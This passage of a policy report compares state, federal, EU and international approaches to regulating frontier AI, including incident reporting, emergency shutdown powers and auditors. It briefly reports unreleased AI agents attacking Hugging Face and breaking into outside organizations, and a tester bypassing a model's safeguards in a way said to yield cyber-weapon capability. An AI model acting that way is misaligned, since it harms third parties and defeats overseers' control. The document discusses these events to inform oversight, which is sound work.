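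Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI in November. According to CalMatters, he wants to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. That claim goes beyond missing paperwork, and the lawsuit should count as a success for SB 53 only if a court relies on the law. There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

There is also no public count of incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The emergency office must begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries in 2027. If the first summary shows no reports, there may have been no reportable incidents, or companies may have missed or hidden some. Legislators could reduce this ambiguity by requiring each large developer to certify every quarter that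 it had nothing to report. Large developers already send the office summaries of internal risk about every three months. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes that SB 53 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A false certificate could then expose a company to a penalty even if nobody could prove when it discovered the incident.

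The reporting trigger has so far proved too narrow to produce the evidence that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want from the law. The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and from outside investigators who agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The available record is not enough to tell whether publishing a framework made any company more careful, because most large developers had safety policies before 2026 and the summer's incidents put them under pressure unrelated to SB 53.

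### What California may add

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up the two auditor laws and draft stronger rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November and would reverse several concessions in SB 53. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, and contractors would regain whistleblower protection. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would become mandatory at every stage from training to release. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, as the regulator did in the Gujarat experiment.

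The plan also sets conditions for an emergency shutdown, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. These safeguards limit the damage from a false alarm but do less to prevent a missed emergency, because the state still has to find compelling evidence while the model is running.

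OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports part of this agenda. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A drafter who borrows OpenAI's wording should also require companies to report their findings to the state, since a duty to monitor doesn't include a duty to report.

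Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But a California bill signed in 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028. Unless legislators pass an urgency clause by a two-thirds vote, a law requiring companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack would take effect nearly 18 months after that attack.

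### Choosing the office and its powers

A state that wants its own frontier AI law has to decide who will administer it. A new agency can hire staff for the job and focus entirely on frontier AI, but it needs a budget, a director and perhaps two years to become useful. Its cost may also be hard to justify when it has only a handful of companies to supervise.

New York's compromise is a new office inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which already examines companies and writes detailed rules. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so its staff are familiar with the RAISE Act's deadline. According to Government Technology, the new office must publish a report every year. Because the department mainly oversees banks and insurers, it may neglect AI when a bank is failing.

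Emergency agencies are better suited to responding to incidents than to judging safety frameworks. They run around the clock and know whom to call if a model helps someone attack a water system. California's office has begun to acquire some expertise in judging frameworks, now that Michael Chen, one of Singer and Ziosi's co-authors, works there.

Relying on the attorney general alone would be the cheapest option. The office can demand documents and sue, and it needs few permanent AI staff if it hires experts for each case. But it usually acts after something has gone wrong. In Illinois, the emergency agency and the attorney general receive each incident report at the same time, so the attorney general's lawyers can act quickly without having to run the reporting system. However, companies may write more guarded reports when a prosecutor is among the first readers.

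The next decision is how much the office may change without going back to the legislature. New York's rule-making power might not have been enough to cover the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover. An agency's rules can fill in a statute but cannot contradict it, and the RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 53. If the statute counts a loss of control only when it causes death or injury, the office cannot remove that condition by regulation.

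Legislators could set the core definition in the statute and let the office add new kinds of incident, with each addition lapsing after two years unless the legislature adopted it. Companies would face some uncertainty about what they must report, but the state could respond to a new kind of failure within months. Delegating the power to set training or release standards in this way would be riskier, because a mistake could delay a model for everyone.

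States should also decide in advance when they will accept a filing made elsewhere. A useful clause in SB 53 lets the emergency office designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow that requirement also meets California's incident-reporting duty, but if it breaks the requirement, it also breaks California law. The clause does not cover reports filed in New York or Illinois.

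A state could easily accept another government's form, as long as the full report reached the state's own office by its deadline and a false statement in it broke the state's own law. The developer would fill in one form, and each state would still get the information and be able to punish false statements. SB 813 already requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. If Illinois's auditors met California's criteria, one audit could serve both states.

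### Whether one state should govern the nation

Opponents of SB 53 object that Californians should not make rules for everybody else. Supporters usually reply that many of the leading developers are based in California and that the others sell there. The Carnegie Endowment made the first of these points when the law passed. New York's RAISE Act likewise applies to models available in the state, wherever the developer is based.

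This reply shows that the states have a legitimate interest in frontier AI, but people in Ohio still can't vote for California's legislators. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states and praised California's influence on AI policy "beyond our borders", which makes the objection harder to dismiss. The three states with frontier statutes contain only about a fifth of the US population. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, but more state laws would still leave people in states without one unrepresented.

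Ohioans have no vote in California, but this matters little for disclosure rules, since Ohioans can read OpenAI's framework too and the rules don't change the version of ChatGPT they use. California therefore has a good case for requiring disclosure and fast incident reports from the developers it hosts, even if no other state agrees. It has a much weaker case for setting training standards alone, because those would affect users in every state. Congress could override either kind of rule.

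## Setting the rules through a federal agency

No federal statute makes an agency responsible for keeping frontier models safe. Yet in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its own. Federal officials therefore already have power over frontier developers, but few written rules govern how they use it, and the FRONTIER Act would add some.

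### What exists without a statute

CAISI's mandate comes from the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to sign voluntary agreements with developers, to act as the industry's main contact in government, and to test models for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI can tell a company that its model did badly in testing, but the company can still release the model.

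On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a voluntary review of models before release. Under the process described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a developer may submit a model, which agencies measure against a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

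A developer would struggle to contest the result. Wilson Sonsini notes that the record is classified and that agencies will share their assessments only "as appropriate". Outsiders could not read the general rules either. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August, but its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

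The accord of 29 September covers what companies do themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four commitments: controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Reuters reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

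The accord has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one might be deceiving its customers, which would fall under the FTC's authority.

The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC does not need an AI statute to do this because the general law it enforces covers nearly every business. But that law does not specify how safe a model must be, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

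The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News reported on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. The force coordinates federal policy and is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, but without a statute it cannot write binding rules for developers. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around 1 February 2027.

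### How the administration held back models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so the order also cut off Americans.

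The letter gave no details, and the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models.

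Commerce relied on export control law, which lets it send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), applying export law to the mere use of an AI model was unprecedented.

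Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems with the legal basis. First, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but barred nearly all foreigners, even those from allied countries. Second, it had to treat using a chatbot as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

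Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can partly copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software, where the rules on foreigners inside the country do not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

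Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so it might cover answers that help someone build hacking tools. On that theory, a ban on all access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers, which was disputed. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

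A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving judges little time to rule. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models" as well as Fable and Mythos.

The White House used a request rather than a legal order to limit OpenAI's release. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, but the request was hard to refuse because the company had just seen Commerce shut down a rival's models.

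CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that by July the administration was dictating who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

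### Testing the worry about unwritten power

Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety laws, told Gold that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Much of the evidence supports him. Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed an order on AI. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that nothing in the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement under a different law. The order and the letter are consistent, but a developer who relied on the order to judge its risks would have been badly misled.

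The evidence that the administration was punishing Anthropic is weaker. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that when the order was signed on 2 June, a Cato Institute analyst warned that the administration could use the order's process for choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. But the White House soon restricted OpenAI too, which suggests it was worried about the models' capabilities as well as Anthropic.

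The government's speed also counts in its favour. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, a months-long process would have left the public exposed. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The episode is therefore a better argument for requiring written grounds and a right of appeal than for denying the government the power to halt models.

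### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place developers in three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers would also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Financial thresholds over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
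| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Registration; a published framework; a yearly audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would go beyond SB 53, which relies on each developer's own standards. Developers would also have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not mention CAISI or require any agency to test models itself.

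The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Drafters could let the Under Secretary lower thresholds temporarily, subject to a vote in Congress.

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A federally licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could permit a lot of risk. If one IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to a $10 trillion disaster, the expected cost is $1 billion, which the benefits of a popular product could easily outweigh. Another competent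 IVO could estimate the chance at 1 in 100, which would make the expected cost $100 billion.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommended changes. The bill lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

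Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might attract more firms to a small market, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful. The main remaining pressure would be the risk of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

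### One developer's path through the tiers

Suppose the bill is in force and a new company starts training its first frontier model in year 1. Its revenue and spending are spread evenly through each year.

| Year | Revenue | AI development spending | 36-month revenue | 36-month spending | Tier at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $300 million | $10 million | $300 million | Frontier |
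| 2 | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $210 million | $1.5 billion | Large |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $4 billion | $1.71 billion | $5.5 billion | Large |
| 4 | $4 billion | $7 billion | $5.7 billion | $12.2 billion | Very large |

The company's status under the bill depends on its totals on the first day of each month. It becomes large on 1 August of year 2 and has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Under the state statutes, it would not become a large developer until January of year 4, after its first year with revenue above $500 million. Under the bill, it becomes very large in November of year 4, although it has never earned $5 billion in a single year. It must then normally hire an IVO within 90 days.

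On 1 March of year 5, the IVO concludes that the company's newest model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 4 March. On 5 March, the Secretary issues a provisional order to stop the model's use. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too close to wait.

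The company has until 15 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 14 April. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 19 April. A final order issued on 18 April would last 90 days, until 17 July, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

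Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. This hypothetical company earns about $11 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take nearly all its revenue. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, might treat the fine as a business expense. The bill's prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations would be a stronger deterrent for its executives.

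### Gaps in the emergency power

The emergency power would be much better defined than the one Commerce used in June. An order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. The government could limit an order to certain users or uses, for example to block hacking requests without withdrawing the whole model. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

But under the bill, a court could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The Secretary could impose a similar order, withdraw it just as quickly and never have to defend its factual basis in court. The bill could instead let the court hear an urgent challenge within a week while the order stays in force.

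The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk is imminent because it exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. Requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a stated period, such as six months, would make "imminent" mean what most readers expect.

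The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would bind the president too. However, Commerce could still argue that it was acting on a different ground, such as military-intelligence use, which it cited in June. A developer could ask a court to declare an improper restriction unenforceable, but that would help little against an informal request like the one to OpenAI. Congress could require officials to report such requests to it within a few days.

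### Licensing, a commission or a Commerce office

Under a licensing system like the one the FDA runs for drugs, a company may not sell a new product until the agency approves it on evidence from trials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. Overworked regulators would therefore delay useful models under licensing but miss dangerous ones under the Act. Licensing also gives companies a strong reason to produce good evidence, because they cannot sell the product without it.

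Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a major study of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep changing their models and customers connect them to other software, so it is hard to say what the agency has approved. Drug reviewers usually know which kinds of harm to look for, but the worst harms from AI may have no precedent. AI risks can also spread between systems, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing in the future, because better tests and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems.

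Timing is another difficulty. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months, and a frontier developer may replace its model in that time. Approval before sale would also come too late for a model that causes harm before release, as the unreleased agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Preventing such harm would require a licence for training or internal use, which would be much more intrusive. For now, the bill's combination of assessments and emergency orders is easier to defend than a licence for every model.

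An independent commission could run either system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. These rules make sudden policy changes less likely, but commissions can stall. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act, and it lost its quorum for long periods in 2019 and 2020 and again in 2025. Fixed terms also may not protect a commission's independence if the president can dismiss members early. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member take effect while it considered whether Congress could restrict such dismissals.

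An office inside Commerce would be quicker to set up and could draw on CAISI's experts, but Commerce exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so Congress moved regulation to a separate body in 1974.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and could issue an emergency order against the Under Secretary's advice. Senate confirmation would give the Under Secretary more standing. The bill could also require the Secretary to give Congress reasons for rejecting the Under Secretary's advice.

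### One rulebook and its risks

The strongest argument for a federal agency is that it could set one standard for products sold everywhere, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagree about how much states could add to that standard. The agency could also use classified information that states may never see.

Only the federal government can make binding agreements with other countries about access and testing. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet the June order cut off British users along with everyone else. An agreement could have given Britain advance warning and set terms for continued access.

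Concentrating power in one agency also gives the industry more to gain by capturing it. The June order set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that technology companies had pressed President Trump over the order and that Sacks had reportedly objected to him personally. This is weak evidence of capture, because Trump also worried about competition with China and the shorter review may have been a compromise. Ferguson has warned of another form of capture, in which large companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out smaller rivals. The bill's financial tiers reduce that danger by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties.

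Deadlock is the more immediate problem. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that the White House's unpredictable blocking of models has created more room than ever for a deal in Congress. Even a quick deal would take time to work, although the emergency power would be available at once. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first regulations would be due in late December and the frameworks in July 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in March 2028, very large developers could wait until March 2029 to hire one.

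Presidents can also reverse federal policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes how the same administration then moved from removing safety reviews to intervening in releases. A statute would survive a change of president, but a hostile administration could still appoint a passive Under Secretary, write weak regulations and bring no cases.

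As a partial safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general who opted in receive incident reports and IVO reports and sue developers for violating most of the federal duties, but not issue emergency orders. A case by the US Attorney General would also pause a state's case over the same violations, and a lenient federal settlement could then end it. Congress could prevent this by letting the states object to a settlement and requiring a judge to find it adequate.

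## Setting the rules through an international body

Congress can regulate any developer in the United States, but it has little power over a company in Beijing or Paris whose model helps somebody attack an American hospital. A country that restrains its own developers may also lose business, and perhaps military advantage, to a country that doesn't. Both problems are reasons for international rules. No global body can yet impose such rules on companies, although the European Union imposes them across its 27 member states.

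### Why countries may regulate too little on their own

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. They add that the geopolitical rewards of fast development discourage governments from regulating enough. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be subject to the rules the paper discusses.

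A simple game illustrates the incentive. Suppose countries A and B each host half of the world's frontier developers, and each can restrain its developers or let them race. Restraint costs a country $30 billion a year in delays and safety work. If a country lets its developers race, they cause $40 billion a year of expected damage, half at home and half in the other country. If only one country restrains its developers, $15 billion of its business moves to the other. The table gives the yearly result for A, then for B, in billions of dollars.

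| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | −30 / −30 | −65 / −5 |
| A races | −5 / −65 | −40 / −40 |

Both countries do better if both restrain than if both race. But each gains $25 billion by racing, whatever the other does. Racing would pay even if no business moved, because a country that restrains its developers bears the full $30 billion cost and keeps only $20 billion of the benefit.

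The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own developers are. If racing developers in each country caused $100 billion of damage, $50 billion of it would fall within that country. That exceeds the $45 billion in costs and lost business, so each country would restrain its developers without any agreement. The result also depends on the cost of the rule. Disclosure duties like those in SB 53 are cheap enough for one country to adopt alone, but a limit on training runs might not be.

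Some American officials would reject the game's assumptions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If a lead prevents damage, restraint has a larger downside than the table shows. But a lead over China would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

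### Four kinds of institution

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed proposals for international AI bodies in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and sorted them into seven models, from building scientific consensus to sharing the benefits of AI. Four designs are most directly relevant to safety rules, and each has a precedent in another field.

| Design | Precedent | Time to build | What an AI version could verify |
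|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 2 years from founding (1988) to first report (1990) | The state of the evidence, but no company's conduct |
| Certification of national regulators | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | About 54 years from its founding convention (1944) to compulsory audits of governments (1999) | Whether a country has adequate laws, staff and inspections |
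| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 13 years from founding (1957) to the treaty requiring most countries to open all their nuclear material to inspection (1970) | How many chips a data centre holds and, with more access, what they do |
| Club with trade penalties | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 3 years from signature (1987) to a ban on imports of the main chemicals from non-members (1990) | Trade in chips and products; it needs inspectors for the rest |

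#### A scientific panel

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments nominate experts, who review published research and write a joint report. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for governments to dispute the findings later. Ho and colleagues propose a similar Commission on Frontier AI, but warn that it would have little research to draw on and that governments might politicize its work.

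A panel cannot check whether a company's safety claims are true, but it could change what governments do by changing how much damage they expect. In the game, a country restrains its developers if it expects $50 billion of damage at home, but not if it expects $20 billion. Climate policy suggests this may be slow, as the Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC was founded.

#### Certifying national regulators

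The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes aviation safety standards, governments put them into national law, and ICAO audits the governments rather than the airlines. Other countries impose the penalties. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating after judging that its regulator fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in 2023.

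Robert Trager and colleagues adapted this system to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

Such audits would be far less intrusive than inspections of laboratories, because the auditors would mainly examine a regulator's powers, staff and records. They would learn little about any particular model, and a country might pass even if its agency was reluctant to enforce a good law. The United States would probably fail now because it has no federal frontier safety law, so Congress would have to pass something like the FRONTIER Act before the country could be certified.

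#### Inspection

Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors count, seal and film the material, then compare what they find with the declarations. They aim to notice if about eight kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to plutonium. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 32,000 of them running for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or a power company. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centres. Some, such as satellite imagery, don't require the suspected country's permission, but inspections do. Other methods rely on rules about the chips themselves.

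Inspectors could count the chips in a building more easily than they could tell what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and a developer could split training across several sites. Inspectors would need computing logs, or chips that securely record their own use, and developers would worry about losing trade secrets. Inspectors can also miss what a country doesn't declare. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War.

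#### A club with trade penalties

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to stop trading in them with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

In the two-country game, a penalty of more than $25 billion would remove the gain from racing while the other country restrains its developers. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If inspectors detected only half of all violations, a $50 billion penalty would cost a cheating country $25 billion on average, so it would break even.

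Getting started is harder, because if A restrains its developers while B is still racing, A's result falls from −40 to −65, even if A threatens B with a penalty. To deal with this, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only after the countries with most of the world's advanced chips had joined.

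*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a club with certification and monitoring. An international agency would certify national regimes, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Losing access to these chips would be a powerful penalty because few companies can produce them, but it would work better against a small importer than against the United States, which designs most of them. China is trying to make its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

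### The European Union's binding rules

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and puts the strictest duties on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, so the Act covers some models that SB 53 does not.

The news site Arab48 (2026) summarizes the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also:

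- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

These extra duties also apply to developers that release such a model under an open licence. The risks they cover go beyond the American definition of catastrophic risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

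#### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. To help companies comply, independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

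Although signing the code is voluntary, Meta must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the Act. The code also fills in details that the American statutes handle differently. For example, it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 generally requires a report only when there is physical harm.

#### Powers and fines

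The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

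The Commission also has something close to a power to halt models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. But its power covers only the European market, so it could stop OpenAI from offering a model in Germany but not from training or using the same model in California. The Brussels effect may still lead developers to change a model everywhere.

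The procedure also protects developers. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets rules for choosing independent experts, giving them access to a model and protecting confidential information (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A provider can see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before being fined. Anthropic had no comparable process when the US Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

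#### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

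Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. In the first, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough. In sending the requests, it did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

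The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their models' break-ins at outside organizations, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had found that the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to exclude an attack by unreleased agents. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is right. The Commission also describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary. American legislators who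 copy the Act should therefore state plainly whether their law applies before release.

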